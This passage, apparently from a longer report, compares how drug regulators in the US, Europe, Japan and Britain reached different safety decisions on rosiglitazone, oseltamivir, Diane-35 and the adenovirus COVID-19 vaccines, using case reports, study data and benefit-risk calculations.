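The FDA and the EMA also disagreed about whether rosiglitazone did more good than harm for any patients. Pouwels and van Grootheest note that the FDA's decision implied it did for the people who would still get it, while the EMA could not identify any such group. Perrone quotes Nissen as saying that no patients respond only to rosiglitazone. Whether such patients exist is a question of fact, and the answer should be the same in the United States and Europe, so different laws and health systems can't fully explain this part of the disagreement.

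Pouwels and van Grootheest thought the evidence had not become much clearer since 2007 either. The FDA's two offices had not changed their opinions. But the agencies could no longer wait for better data, because RECORD had reported its final results and TIDE, a new trial designed to test the drug's effect on the heart, had been on hold since July.

### The FDA changes its mind

The FDA told GlaxoSmithKline to arrange an independent review of RECORD. Researchers at the Duke Clinical Research Institute went back through the patients' records and decided again which events were heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths. Their results confirmed the original findings, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*.

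In November 2013 the FDA removed its 2010 restrictions on prescribing and dispensing rosiglitazone. FDA's *Rosiglitazone-containing Diabetes Medicines* (2013) states that recent data did not show a higher risk of heart attack than with the standard drugs metformin and sulfonylurea. The agency described the review as "adequate assurance" that the signal was no longer so worrying, according to BioCentury's *FDA easing Avandia restrictions* (2013). It ended the rest of the special safety programme in December 2015. Nissen called the 2013 decision "a case of regulatory hubris" in the title of a BMJ article.

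The Duke review does not show that the FDA was right in 2010 and the EMA wrong. It could correct mistakes in how the original committee had classified events, but it could not blind the trial after the fact or add patients, so a modest increase in heart attacks remained possible.

The review also addressed a different question from the EMA's. It compared rosiglitazone with metformin and sulfonylurea, but Europe had suspended the drug partly because patients who needed this type of drug could take pioglitazone instead. Finding that rosiglitazone was no worse than the older drugs does not identify anyone who needs it in particular, so the review did not meet the EMA's condition for lifting the suspension.

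In July 2011 the Australian and British regulators both warned that pioglitazone, the alternative to rosiglitazone, was linked to bladder cancer. According to Kemp‐Casey, Mintzes and colleagues (2022), in *Pioglitazone use in Australia and the United Kingdom following drug safety advisories*, the Australian notice stressed the higher risk in men, while the British one asked doctors to take particular care with elderly patients. This weakened the EMA's case a little, since pioglitazone was less safe than it had seemed in 2010.

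New analysis therefore settled the matter for the FDA, though not for its critics, and did not lead the two agencies to agree.

### Oseltamivir and the Japanese teenagers

Oseltamivir, which Roche sells as Tamiflu, is an antiviral drug for flu. Japanese doctors prescribed far more of it than doctors elsewhere, and in the mid-2000s some researchers suspected that it caused abnormal behaviour in children with flu. In 2006 the FDA added a caution to the American label after reports, mostly from Japan, of delirium and self-injury, but it did not bar the drug for any age group.

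In February 2007 two Japanese junior high school students taking oseltamivir jumped from buildings and died. The next month an emergency letter ordered doctors to stop prescribing it to flu patients aged 10 to 19. *Life-Threatening Abnormal Behavior Incidence in 10–19 Year Old Patients Administered Neuraminidase Inhibitors* notes an exception for patients at high risk from flu. Use in that age group dropped by 63.2 per cent immediately afterwards, according to *Japanese Surveillance Systems and Treatment for Influenza*.

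The reports could have come mostly from Japan even if treated children faced the same risk everywhere, provided that Japanese doctors prescribed the drug more often and reported more of the cases they saw. Suppose they give it to 3 million children in a winter, doctors in another country give it to 300,000, and 1 in 100,000 treated children behaves dangerously in both countries. Japan will have 30 cases and the other country 3. If Japanese doctors have read about such cases in the news and report half of them, while doctors in the other country report a tenth, regulators will see about 15 Japanese reports and probably none from the other country. The same pattern could also arise if something about Japanese children, or the way their doctors used the drug, made them more vulnerable.

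*Oseltamivir Prescription and Regulatory Actions Vis-à-Vis Abnormal Behavior Risk in Japan* used prescription counts from a nationwide pharmacy database to correct for the number of patients. Between the 2006 and 2008 fiscal years, reports of abnormal behaviour among patients aged 10 to 19 fell by more than half. But reports for children under ten rose, so the total fell much less than expected from the drop in teenage prescriptions.

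The researchers took this as a sign that younger children were also at risk. Younger children still had fewer reports per prescription than teenagers, but the researchers could not tell whether teenagers were more vulnerable or doctors were more likely to report teenagers' cases. Publicity could have had a large effect on both numbers, since doctors had more reason to report a six-year-old's delirium after the two deaths.

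### Separating the drug from the flu

The usual checks on a reaction's timing work badly here. Abnormal behaviour in flu patients generally appears within 48 hours of the start of the illness, which is also when doctors are supposed to start oseltamivir. A child who becomes delirious on the second day of flu will usually have just taken the drug, whether or not the drug is responsible. The delirium will also fade as the child recovers. FDA staff could link ticagrelor to heart block with 27 well-described cases, but even several hundred equally good reports could leave the cause of the abnormal behaviour in doubt.

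Japan's restriction inadvertently produced more useful evidence. Doctors who could not give teenagers oseltamivir could still give them zanamivir, an inhaled drug of the same class. *Characteristics of pediatric adverse drug reaction reports*, a study of Japan's national database, shows that reports linking abnormal behaviour to oseltamivir were most prominent in 2007, and those linking it to zanamivir in 2009. Among patients aged 10 to 19, the database contains 216 such reports for zanamivir and 142 for oseltamivir. If something peculiar to oseltamivir had been the main cause, the reports should not have shifted to zanamivir when patients switched to it.

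The two drugs act on the virus in the same way, so they might still have shared a side effect. To test that, investigators needed flu patients who had taken neither drug, and a survey of doctors across Japan found abnormal behaviour in those patients too. Research groups funded by the health ministry concluded that influenza itself was the likely cause, according to *National Surveillance of Influenza-Associated Encephalopathy in Japan over Six Years*. Studies in the United States and other countries found no link between oseltamivir and neurological disorders.

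Some researchers still suspect that the drug affects behaviour. *Safety analysis of Oseltamivir and Baloxavir Marboxil after market approval* discusses several ways it might do so. For example, inflammation during flu might weaken the body's defences against the drug, so that more of it reaches the brain. The study also cites reviews of trials and cohort studies that point towards a link. Cases have also appeared outside Japan. Fares, Zgheib and colleagues (2020) describe one in *Oseltamivir-induced behavioral changes in a female Lebanese adolescent* and found no earlier reports from Lebanon. Like the Japanese cases, this single case can't show whether the drug or the flu was responsible.

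It is hard to say whether the restriction protected anyone. The 2008 reports included no deaths or falls, but since April 2007 the ministry had also advised families to watch any child with a flu-like illness, whatever medicine the child was taking. According to the study of the pharmacy data, this advice may explain the improvement. Unlike the restriction, it could protect children whether the danger came from the drug or the flu.

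By 2016 most experts accepted that oseltamivir did not cause the behaviour, but the restriction was still in force. The ministry lifted it in 2018, 11 years after the two deaths.

### Why agencies differ on shared evidence

Regulators can agree about the evidence and still make different decisions, because the right decision also depends on what patients would lose if the drug were withdrawn. Suppose two agencies in different countries both think there is a 40 per cent chance that a drug causes 5 extra heart attacks a year in every 1,000 patients. The expected harm is 2 extra heart attacks a year per 1,000 patients. An agency should withdraw the drug if its patients can switch to an equally good one, but keep it on sale if they have no good alternative and going untreated would do as much harm as 3 heart attacks a year per 1,000 patients.

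The health system and the drug's existing label can both change this calculation. Europe had already restricted rosiglitazone, so the EMA had fewer intermediate steps left than the FDA. Japan gave up less by being cautious about oseltamivir because zanamivir was available, and the two deaths had probably increased the pressure on the ministry to act. American doctors prescribed oseltamivir less than Japanese doctors did and saw fewer cases.

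The dispute inside the FDA in 2007 is a good reason not to rely too much on these explanations, which are convenient for regulators because they allow every agency to be right. Two FDA offices had the same data, law and patients, but only one wanted to withdraw rosiglitazone. They differed over how much proof of harm a regulator needs before it acts. Pouwels and van Grootheest conclude that the weight given to benefits and risks was mainly subjective. They also suggest that if the safety office had had the power to decide, rosiglitazone would have left the American market in 2007, three years before it left Europe.

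Both agencies published reasons for their decisions in 2010, so outsiders could compare them and see that the agencies disagreed about which patients needed the drug. According to Brennan, the head of the FDA's surveillance office wrote that in sharing information, "transparency, rather than harmonized outcome, is the primary goal". The founders of the regulators' monthly meeting had a similar aim.

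No international body could have imposed a common decision in either case, and the right one is not obvious. If the FDA had been forced to follow the EMA on rosiglitazone in 2010, Americans would have lost the drug over a danger that the FDA considered much less worrying three years later, while the reverse would have left Europeans with a drug that the EMA thought no identifiable group of them needed.

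A much weaker power would have been useful in Japan. Once the ministry's own research groups had concluded that flu was the likely cause, someone could have required it to review the restriction by a fixed date and explain why teenagers still could not have the drug. Regulators abroad could read the same studies, but they had no authority to require this.

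## Diane-35, 2013: a dispute settled by a binding European decision

The European Commission can overrule a national regulator within the European Union, whereas nobody could make the FDA or the EMA change its decision when they disagreed about rosiglitazone. The Commission used this power in July 2013, when it required France to allow sales of Diane-35, an acne drug that the French regulator had suspended.

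Diane-35, from the German company Bayer, is a daily pill for women. One ingredient, cyproterone acetate, blocks male hormones and so reduces acne and unwanted hair. The other, ethinylestradiol, is an oestrogen found in many contraceptive pills. Together they also prevent ovulation. Like those contraceptives, Diane-35 raises the risk of blood clots. A clot usually forms in a leg vein but can travel to the lungs, and 1 to 2 per cent of clots in the veins are fatal.

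Germany authorised Diane-35 in 1985 and France in 1987, each under its own national procedure, and the labels differed between countries. France authorised it for acne only. Finland authorised it as a contraceptive for women with acne, while the Swedish label included an instruction to doctors not to use it for contraception.

### What the French agency found

In 2011 the French medicines agency, ANSM, asked Bayer for evidence on Diane-35 as part of a review of all medicines authorised before 2005. ANSM's *Réévaluation du rapport bénéfice/risque de DIANE 35* (2013) describes seven deaths reported to the French database since 1987 among women who had taken the drug or a generic copy. Other illnesses seemed to explain three. ANSM could not rule out the drug in the other four. Three of those women had a confirmed or suspected clot in the lungs, and one had a clot in the brain. A search for clot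 reports had missed one of the four because it was coded as a loss of consciousness and only the written account mentioned a suspected clot.

The database also held 113 reports of clots in the veins, 25 of them in women aged 18 or younger. In 40 of the 113, the woman had a risk factor her doctor could have known about beforehand, such as obesity or a family history of clots.

Such reports can't show how common clots are, so ANSM turned to a Danish study by Lidegaard and colleagues that followed about 1.2 million women. These are its results for Diane-35 and some of the contraceptive pills:

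| What the women took | Vein clots per 10,000 women per year | Risk relative to no hormonal contraception, adjusted (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No hormonal contraception | 3.7 | 1 |
| Pill with levonorgestrel (an older type) | 7.5 | 2.19 (1.74–2.75) |
| Pill with desogestrel (a newer type) | 11.8 | 4.21 (3.63–4.87) |
| Pill with drospirenone (a newer type) | 9.3 | 4.47 (3.91–5.11) |
| Diane-35 or a generic copy | 9.0 | 4.10 (3.37–4.99) |

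The adjusted risk for Diane-35 is higher than the raw rates suggest (9.0 is only 2.4 times 3.7), probably because the women taking it were younger than those taking nothing and would have had fewer clots without it.

ANSM set this risk against a modest benefit. In the best trial, inflamed acne spots fell by about 65 per cent on Diane-35 and by 49 per cent on a placebo. Sales and prescribing figures also imply that about four in five French prescriptions were for contraception, a use that France had never approved. General practitioners accounted for 60 per cent of sales and gave contraception as the reason for 89 per cent of their prescriptions. Gynaecologists accounted for 37 per cent of sales and gave that reason for 77 per cent of their prescriptions. Dermatologists accounted for only 3 per cent of sales.

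On 30 January 2013, ANSM (2013) announced that it would suspend Diane-35 and its generics within three months. Doctors were to stop prescribing them at once, but women could keep taking them until their next appointment. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, the decision surprised French doctors because two days earlier the agency's director had asked them on the radio only to stop prescribing the drug as a contraceptive.

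### How a national suspension becomes a European question

European regulators share case reports through EudraVigilance, and the European Union forbids companies from refusing reports from patients. A national authority can also send the others a rapid alert if it thinks a medicine may need urgent action. Regulators do not have to make a decision when they read a case report or receive an alert.

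Under the Urgent Union procedure in Article 107i of Directive 2001/83/EC, a member state that is considering suspending a medicine because of safety data must inform the other states, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the Commission. According to the EMA, this automatically starts a European review. Directive 2012/26/EU ruled out the slower ordinary referral in such cases. If public health requires it, a state can still suspend the medicine at home until the European decision.

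France asked for a review under Article 107i on 4 February, five days after its announcement, and PRAC opened it that week. A regulator that uses Article 107i to warn other member states also agrees to let them judge its decision.

For medicines with national authorisations, such as Diane-35, PRAC's recommendation then goes to a coordination group in which each member state has a vote. The states carry out a unanimous position directly, but if the group reaches only a majority, the Commission makes a decision that binds them all, according to the European Medicines Agency's *PRAC recommendations on Diane 35*.

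### The numbers in front of PRAC

The fullest account of PRAC's evidence is the European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report cyproterone acetate/ethinylestradiol (2 mg/0.035 mg) containing medicinal products* (2013). Clinical trials were of little use. None of the 2,455 women who took Diane-35 in Bayer's ten trials had a clot, but by the rule of three this excludes only a risk above about 1 in 800. Studies that followed users in ordinary life found 148 clots in 231,165 woman-years, or 64 per 100,000 women per year. In four studies that compared users with women on no hormonal contraception, the estimated relative risk ranged from 4.1 to 17.6. Pooling them gave 4.7 or 5.9, depending on the method.

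By 30 January 2013, Bayer had received 968 reports of clots worldwide, 76 of them fatal. The company estimated total use at 75 million woman-years, so its reports of clots in the veins came to about 1 per 100,000 woman-years, roughly a sixtieth of the rate in the follow-up studies. Over the next five weeks, with the French decision in the news, Bayer received another 175 reports, 15 of them fatal. Some were about clots from as long ago as 1982.

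EudraVigilance held 559 European reports in which the drug was a suspected cause, 34 of which involved a death. Only 120 of the 559 came from France, so PRAC could see far more cases than ANSM had in its own database. The additional cases showed no new trend. Regulators had known about the clot risk for years, and in 2002 a European working party had agreed on a warning for the label. Only 11 of the 15 countries then in the EU adopted the wording in full.

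The EMA's study of health records showed that doctors elsewhere also prescribed the drug for contraception. Doctors recorded contraception as the reason for 67 per cent of British prescriptions, 62 per cent of German ones and 43 per cent of French ones, though a third of the French records contained no specific reason. Some of the women prescribed the drug for contraception may also have had acne, which the records could not show.

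ANSM and PRAC disagreed about whether Diane-35 was a reliable contraceptive. In Bayer's largest trial, two women became pregnant in 21,196 monthly cycles, a rate of 0.12 pregnancies per 100 women per year, with an upper limit of 0.44. PRAC considered this adequate and comparable to approved contraceptives. ANSM wanted a new study that met current European guidelines, because women who relied on the drug might otherwise face an unknown risk of pregnancy.

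PRAC's position on how the drug compares with other pills is less clear. The EMA's public summary puts the clot risk at 1.5 to 2 times that of pills containing levonorgestrel, and possibly the same as with newer pills. But the assessment report finds no conclusive evidence that the risk is higher than with any contraceptive pill, including those containing levonorgestrel, because the recent studies lacked data on other causes of clots.

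On 16 May, PRAC recommended by 31 votes out of 32 that the drug stay on sale under tighter conditions. It said doctors should prescribe the drug only for unwanted hair or for moderate to severe acne linked to male hormones, and for acne only after creams or antibiotics had failed. Women at high risk of clots or already on another hormonal contraceptive should not take it. PRAC also wanted warning material for doctors and patients, and two studies of why doctors prescribed the drug and whether the new measures worked. It no longer supported using the drug for hair loss, because there was little evidence that it helped.

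Isabelle Robine, the French member and one of the two lead assessors, cast the only vote against. She argued that the evidence of benefit in acne was thin, and that confusion over what the drug was for exposed women to an unnecessary risk of clots.

### France suspends the drug anyway

The next day, ANSM's *Diane 35 et ses génériques* (2013) announced that the French suspension would take effect on 21 May as planned, and called PRAC's recommendation only a first step. The coordination group endorsed the recommendation on 29 May by 26 votes to 1, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Cyproterone- and ethinylestradiol-containing medicines*. Because one member, presumably France, voted against it, the matter went to the Commission.

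On 25 July the Commission issued its binding decision, 168 days after PRAC opened the review. France had to lift its suspension, and ANSM soon announced that it would (Le Quotidien du Médecin, 2013). Every other member state where the drug was on sale had to adopt the new restrictions. This time no government could omit part of the warning, as four had done after 2002.

The decision was binding, but French pharmacies did not get the drug back until 15 January 2014, nearly six months later. ANSM's *Diane 35 et ses génériques* (2014), a letter to doctors and pharmacists, set out the narrower use and the stronger warnings. RAPS describes the French regulators as slow to let the drug return and notes that they had recently been through several scandals. The companies also had to change their leaflets, which may explain some of the delay.

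### A regulator corrected, or a cautious one overruled?

The first argument against the French suspension is that, in the Danish figures, Diane-35 carried about the same clot risk as pills containing desogestrel or drospirenone, which France left on sale as second-choice contraceptives. Women who switched from Diane-35 to one of those pills would have had about as many clots as before.

A switch to levonorgestrel would have helped more. If the risk on Diane-35 is 64 clots per 100,000 women per year, 1.5 to 2 times the risk on levonorgestrel, then switching 100,000 women would prevent about 21 to 32 clots a year, and less than one death a year if 1 to 2 per cent of clots are fatal. But women whose acne had not responded to other treatments would have lost a drug that helped them. Britain's regulator also reviewed the drug and told prescribers in *Cyproterone acetate with ethinylestradiol (co-cyprindiol)*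 (2013) that its benefits still outweighed its risks.

ANSM's defenders can answer that ANSM judged the drug by how doctors actually used it, rather than by its intended use, as PRAC did. French doctors had prescribed it as a contraceptive for years although it was authorised only for acne, so there was little reason to expect them to follow a new label more closely. PRAC was relying on warning material that nobody had yet shown to work.

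French sales partly support both arguments. They fell by 75 per cent between December 2012 and March 2013, before the suspension took effect, so doctors and patients can respond to a warning. But this warning came with heavy press coverage and the announcement of a ban, while a revised leaflet comes with neither.

Later experience with hydroxyethyl starch supports the French doubts. Infusions of this starch replace lost blood volume, but European regulators restricted them because they can damage the kidneys and increase the risk of death in critically ill patients. Some hospitals kept giving them to such patients. In 2022 the EU suspended the infusions because the restrictions had not worked well enough.

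The size of the vote against France also deserves little weight. Nearly all the other member states had authorised Diane-35 and kept it on sale for years, so voting to suspend it would have meant admitting a long-standing mistake. After the recent scandals, ANSM had its own reason to want to look strict.

On balance, PRAC had the better argument about women with severe acne, since the drug worked for them and the risk was small and well understood. ANSM was right that most prescriptions were for something else, and the final decision was meant to stop such prescribing across Europe. After the drug's return, ANSM's director, Dominique Maraninchi, told Le Quotidien du Pharmacien that the agency's opinion had not changed, though he thought the episode had reminded people that Diane-35 was an acne treatment.

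### What made a binding answer possible

France had agreed in advance to be bound by the European system's decisions, so it accepted one that it believed was wrong. That system depends on several things that regulators in different parts of the world mostly do not share.

EU countries share a common market, in which companies sell the same medicines under similar rules. A ban in one country alarms patients and disrupts trade in the others, so governments have a reason to want a single decision. EU countries also have a treaty that gives common institutions the power to make law. The European Union (2010) based its current pharmacovigilance rules on treaty articles about the common market and about safety standards for medicines. Under a purely voluntary arrangement, France could have ignored the Commission, just as some governments ignored part of the working party's advice in 2002.

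A company or government that thinks a Commission decision is unlawful can ask the EU courts to annul it. The judges review whether the Commission followed the law and reasoned properly, but do not redo the medical assessment. If a government refuses to comply with a decision, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice, which can eventually impose a fine. Neither side went to court over Diane-35, but both knew that the other could.

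The member states also pool their assessors. French officials helped lead the assessment, voted on PRAC and in the coordination group, and had their dissent published with the report. France lost, but its officials had seen all the evidence and had their arguments heard, which probably made the result easier to accept. Without pooled assessors, the Commission would have had to overrule a specialised national agency even though the Commission had no comparable expertise.

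A binding decision can still allow differences between countries. When the EU suspended hydroxyethyl starch in 2022, it let member states delay the suspension for a limited time if public health required it. A country whose hospitals still depended on the infusions could use the time to arrange substitutes. France had no such option with Diane-35. It wanted to be stricter than its neighbours, and a permanent exception would have brought back the disagreement that the procedure was meant to end.

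None of this applied outside Europe, although companies sold Diane-35 or its copies in 116 countries, roughly 90 of them outside the EU.

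## Clotting after the AstraZeneca and Janssen COVID-19 vaccines, 2021

In the spring of 2021, EU countries made very different decisions about a COVID-19 vaccine that held a single EU-wide authorisation. Procedures like the one that overruled France on Diane-35 determine whether a company may sell a product, but each government chooses which vaccines to offer and at what age. The EMA could therefore advise governments on that choice but not make it for them.

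AstraZeneca and the University of Oxford developed the vaccine later named Vaxzevria, which uses a modified adenovirus to carry a coronavirus gene into the body. The vaccine from Janssen, part of the American company Johnson & Johnson, works in a similar way. The other two vaccines authorised in Europe at the time, from Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna, use messenger RNA (mRNA) instead.

The EMA later estimated that about 1 in 100,000 people developed dangerous clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine. By the rule of three, a trial would have needed about 300,000 vaccinated people for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. The Pfizer-BioNTech trial, the largest COVID-19 vaccine trial when its results came out, had just over 43,000 participants in total.

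### From one Austrian batch to a European warning

Austria acted first, in early March, by stopping use of one batch after a vaccinated woman died of a clotting disorder. Denmark suspended the whole vaccine on 11 March. Several countries did the same from that day, according to the review *Thrombotic events and COVID-19 vaccines* (Brazete, Aguiar and colleagues, 2021). Germany and France followed within days.

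None of these countries had much evidence of its own. The European Medicines Agency's *Signal assessment report on embolic and thrombotic events (SMQ) with COVID-19 Vaccine* (2021) describes one early group of 30 reports from 15 European countries. Germany had sent six, Austria five and Denmark one. Only ten of the 30 mentioned a clot.

On 18 March PRAC, the European Medicines Agency's safety committee, finished a preliminary review. About 20 million people in Britain, the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway had received the vaccine. Among them, the agency's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021) reports 18 cases of cerebral venous sinus thrombosis, a clot in the veins that drain the brain, and seven cases of clots in many blood vessels at once. The agency knew of nine deaths, mostly among women and people under 55. PRAC judged that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks and that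 a causal link was possible but not proven. Germany and France resumed using the vaccine, but France limited it to people aged 55 and over.

The EMA consulted outside experts on 29 March. Two days later it still had not identified age, sex or medical history as a risk factor. On 7 April it announced a possible link and told doctors and patients to regard the clots as a very rare side effect. PRAC had examined reports received up to 22 March of 62 brain-vein clots and 24 abdominal-vein clots, 18 of them fatal, according to the agency's *AstraZeneca’s COVID-19 vaccine* (2021). By 4 April, with about 34 million people vaccinated, the European database held 169 reports of brain-vein clots. The number had almost tripled in two weeks, much faster than the number of people vaccinated, probably because doctors now knew what to look for.

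The 169 reported cases were nearly five times as many as expected, not counting any that went unreported. Brazete and colleagues put the normal incidence of these brain clots at 15 per million people a year. In the 45 published cases they reviewed, patients fell ill 4 to 26 days after vaccination. Among 34 million people, the normal incidence would produce about 36 cases in 26 days. Brazete and colleagues rightly conclude that there were more cases than expected, but they calculate the expected number over four months, which is too long. Their calculation gives 170 cases, almost exactly the number reported, and so does not show the excess.

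### Clots with too few platelets

Doctors had meanwhile worked out what the illness was. Three groups, one in Norway, one in Germany and Austria, and one in Britain, described patients with clots in unusual places and very few platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. The patients' blood contained antibodies against platelet factor 4, a protein that platelets release. The antibodies presumably activate large numbers of platelets, which then form clots, leaving few platelets in circulation. Doctors already knew that heparin, a standard drug for preventing and treating clots, could in rare cases cause a similar illness. The illness after vaccination is now usually called thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome, or TTS.

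This helped regulators more than a longer list of cases would have. Ordinary clots in the legs and lungs are common and did not seem to be more frequent in vaccinated people, so most reports of them were probably coincidences. A brain clot with a low platelet count and this antibody, however, was a distinct illness that a laboratory could confirm. Japanese doctors never had a comparable test to tell whether oseltamivir or the flu had made a child delirious.

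### Weighing clots against intensive care

Britain's medicines regulator also reported on 7 April that it had 79 clotting cases, 19 of them fatal, from about 20 million vaccinations. It saw a higher risk in younger people. The EMA did not yet think its own data showed this, as Technology Networks' *Oxford–AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine* reports. Britain advised people under 30 to take a different vaccine.

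The Winton Centre, a Cambridge University group that studies how to explain risk, prepared charts for that announcement. The figures below are per 100,000 people and come from its *Weighing up the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021) and, for low exposure, from The Guardian's *How the rate of ICU admissions prevented by having the AstraZeneca vaccine* (2021). The benefits cover 16 weeks. "Low" exposure means roughly the British infection level in March 2021, and "high" means the peak of the winter wave.

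| Age | Serious harms from the vaccine | Intensive-care admissions prevented, low exposure | Intensive-care admissions prevented, high exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| 30–39 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 24.9 |
| 40–49 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 51.5 |
| 50–59 | 0.4 | 10.5 | 95.6 |
| 60–69 | 0.2 | 14.1 | 127.7 |

For people in their twenties, the harm is slightly larger than the benefit at the March level of infection and about a sixth of the benefit at the winter peak. Officials could sensibly have offered the vaccine to every adult in January and withheld it from people under 30 in April, even if their estimate of the clot risk had not changed.

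On 9 April the European Commission asked the EMA for a similar comparison, which the agency published two weeks later as *AstraZeneca’s COVID-19 vaccine: benefits and risks in context*. The agency used three monthly infection rates per 100,000 people: 55 (the European level in September 2020), 401 (March 2021) and 886 (January 2021). For its charts, it assumed the vaccine was 80 per cent effective and counted the benefits over four months.

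As a rough version of the sum, multiply the monthly rate by 4 and by 0.8. Vaccinating 100,000 people then prevents 176 infections at the low rate, 1,283 at the medium rate and 2,835 at the high one. The news agency AFP (2021) reported the EMA's clot rates by age. Dividing the infections prevented by the clots caused shows how severe the infection must be for the vaccine to break even, if we treat one clot as equal to one admission to intensive care:

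| Age | Clots per 100,000 vaccinated | Break-even at the low infection rate | Medium rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 1.9 | 1 infection in 93 needs intensive care | 1 in 675 | 1 in 1,490 |
| 40–49 | 2.1 | 1 in 84 | 1 in 611 | 1 in 1,350 |
| 60–69 | 1.0 | 1 in 176 | 1 in 1,283 | 1 in 2,835 |
| 80 and over | 0.4 | 1 in 440 | 1 in 3,208 | 1 in 7,088 |

Suppose 1 in 500 infected people in their twenties needs intensive care. Vaccinating 100,000 people in this age group would prevent about 0.4 admissions at the low rate, 2.6 at the medium rate and 5.7 at the high rate, and would cause 1.9 clots at all three rates. Older people have fewer clots and are much more likely to need intensive care if infected, so for them the vaccine's benefits clearly outweigh the clotting risk.

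The calculation is crude because it applies one infection rate to every age. The EMA used hospital data by age and also found that the benefits grew with age and with the infection rate. It maintained that the benefits outweighed the risks for all adults.

The clot rates were less certain than they looked, because they came from voluntary reports. The European Medicines Agency's *Interim Opinion of the Committee for Medicinal products for Human Use* (2021) explains that the agency also ran its analysis with a higher rate to allow for under-reporting. In September 2021 the agency dropped the statement that most cases occurred in women under 60, because the difference by age and sex was smaller than it first appeared.

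### Why the age limits differed

Britain recommended an alternative below 30, France set its limit at 55 and Germany generally at 60. Denmark later stopped using the vaccine altogether.

Infection levels alone can't explain this pattern. Infections in March were at the lowest of the three levels in the British charts, while Europe's were at the middle of the EMA's three. The scales differ, but the comparison suggests that Britain had less reason than its neighbours to accept the risk, yet it set the lowest age limit. This may be partly because Britain estimated a lower risk, at 1.1 cases per 100,000 people in their twenties, compared with the EMA's 1.9.

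The availability of other vaccines mattered at least as much. The British and European charts compare a vaccinated person with an unvaccinated one, but a government with plenty of mRNA vaccine is choosing between a clot risk now and a short wait for a different injection. Tran Kiem, Andronico and colleagues (2021), in *Benefits and risks associated with different uses of the COVID-19 vaccine Vaxzevria*, modelled this choice for France from May to September 2021. In their model, if France dropped the AstraZeneca vaccine, people aged 18 to 54 would reach the target of 70 per cent coverage at most about 20 days later, so the vaccine's benefit to them was the protection they would gain in that time.

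The model estimated that continuing to use the vaccine in people aged 55 and over would prevent 355 COVID-19 deaths and cause three deaths from clots. If France offered it to all adults, it would prevent four deaths and cause 12 among people aged 18 to 29, and prevent six and cause nine among people in their thirties. At every age, however, the model estimated that the vaccine would prevent more admissions to intensive care than it would cause.

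Restricting the vaccine also put other people at greater risk, because vaccinated young adults infect fewer people, including older ones. The model predicted 38,100 hospital admissions for COVID-19 if all adults could have the vaccine, 42,400 if only people aged 55 and over could, and 45,900 if nobody could. In the model, an age limit of 55 therefore spared young people a risk that was probably not worth taking for their own benefit, but led to about 4,300 more admissions across the country. Governments that accept the model's numbers can still disagree about whether to ask a 25-year-old to take that risk for other people.

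Denmark's decision makes the most sense for a country with few infections and enough mRNA vaccine to vaccinate everyone soon. If a country that had only the AstraZeneca vaccine had copied Denmark, far more of its people would have died. Tran Kiem and colleagues warn that restricting the vaccine could lead to many more deaths where other vaccines are scarce.

Later research has not settled the question for young adults. *A Quantitative Benefit–Risk Analysis of ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 Vaccine among People under 60*, an Italian study, divided the COVID-19 deaths the vaccine prevented by the deaths it caused. For people in their twenties it found a ratio of 0.70, with an interval from 0.27 to 2.11, so the vaccine could have caused more deaths than it prevented, or fewer. Gonzalez Dorta, Verbeeck and colleagues (2025), in *Utilising the Benefit Risk Assessment of Vaccines (BRAVE) toolkit*, looked back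 at the EU's first year of vaccination and found that the benefits outweighed the risks in every age group. The EMA funded the study and helped to design it. More importantly, the study assumed that nobody who missed this vaccine would have taken another one, whereas France and Denmark were counting on people doing so.

### Six cases in the United States

The FDA had not authorised the AstraZeneca vaccine, so American doctors had no cases of their own after its use. By 12 April, the United States had given more than 6.8 million doses of Janssen's vaccine, and officials had six reports of clots in the brain's veins with low platelets. The patients were women aged 18 to 48 who fell ill 6 to 13 days after vaccination. One had died and another was in critical condition, according to Fornell (2021), in *CDC and FDA Call for Pause on Janssen COVID-19 Vaccine*.

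The number of brain clots alone would hardly have justified alarm. At the normal incidence of 15 per million people a year, 6.8 million people would have about 3.6 such clots in 13 days, and six or more would occur by chance about one time in six. But these six women also had low platelets, and Janssen's vaccine uses the same kind of virus as AstraZeneca's. Six days earlier, the EMA had announced a possible link between AstraZeneca's vaccine and the same combination of clots and low platelets. Because American officials had the European findings, they could recognise six cases as a probable side effect.

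On 13 April the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, recommended a pause in the use of the Janssen vaccine. *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021) announced the recommendation, and the FDA sent the same text to contacts abroad under the greeting "Dear International Colleague".

PRAC had begun investigating clots after Janssen's vaccine at its meeting the week before, when it knew of four serious cases, one of them fatal. The EMA and the FDA could also discuss such cases in confidence, but US officials could have made the connection from what Europe had published.

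*Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* reports that by 21 April, during the pause, officials had confirmed 15 cases, 13 of them in women aged 18 to 49, from 7.98 million doses. The rate was 7.0 per million doses in that group, 0.9 in older women and 11.8 in women in their thirties. The EMA announced a possible link on 20 April but still recommended the vaccine. Three days later the FDA lifted the pause and added a warning to the product information.

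### Why doctors needed to know quickly

Doctors usually treat clots with heparin, but Schuchat and Marks told American doctors that this kind of clot needed different treatment. Brazete and colleagues summarise the early advice, which was to avoid heparin as a precaution, avoid transfusing platelets, use a different type of anticoagulant, and either give concentrated antibodies from donated blood or replace the patient's plasma. Nobody had tested this in a trial. The advice was based on the condition's resemblance to a known reaction to heparin that further doses make worse.

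The advice could help people vaccinated in the week before 13 April, who might still fall ill in the following days and whom the pause could not protect. A doctor who had read the warning could check the platelet count of a patient with a severe headache before giving heparin. The American Hospital Association's *FDA, CDC recommend pause of Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine's use* (2021) gives the purpose of the pause as preparing health workers to diagnose, treat and report such cases.

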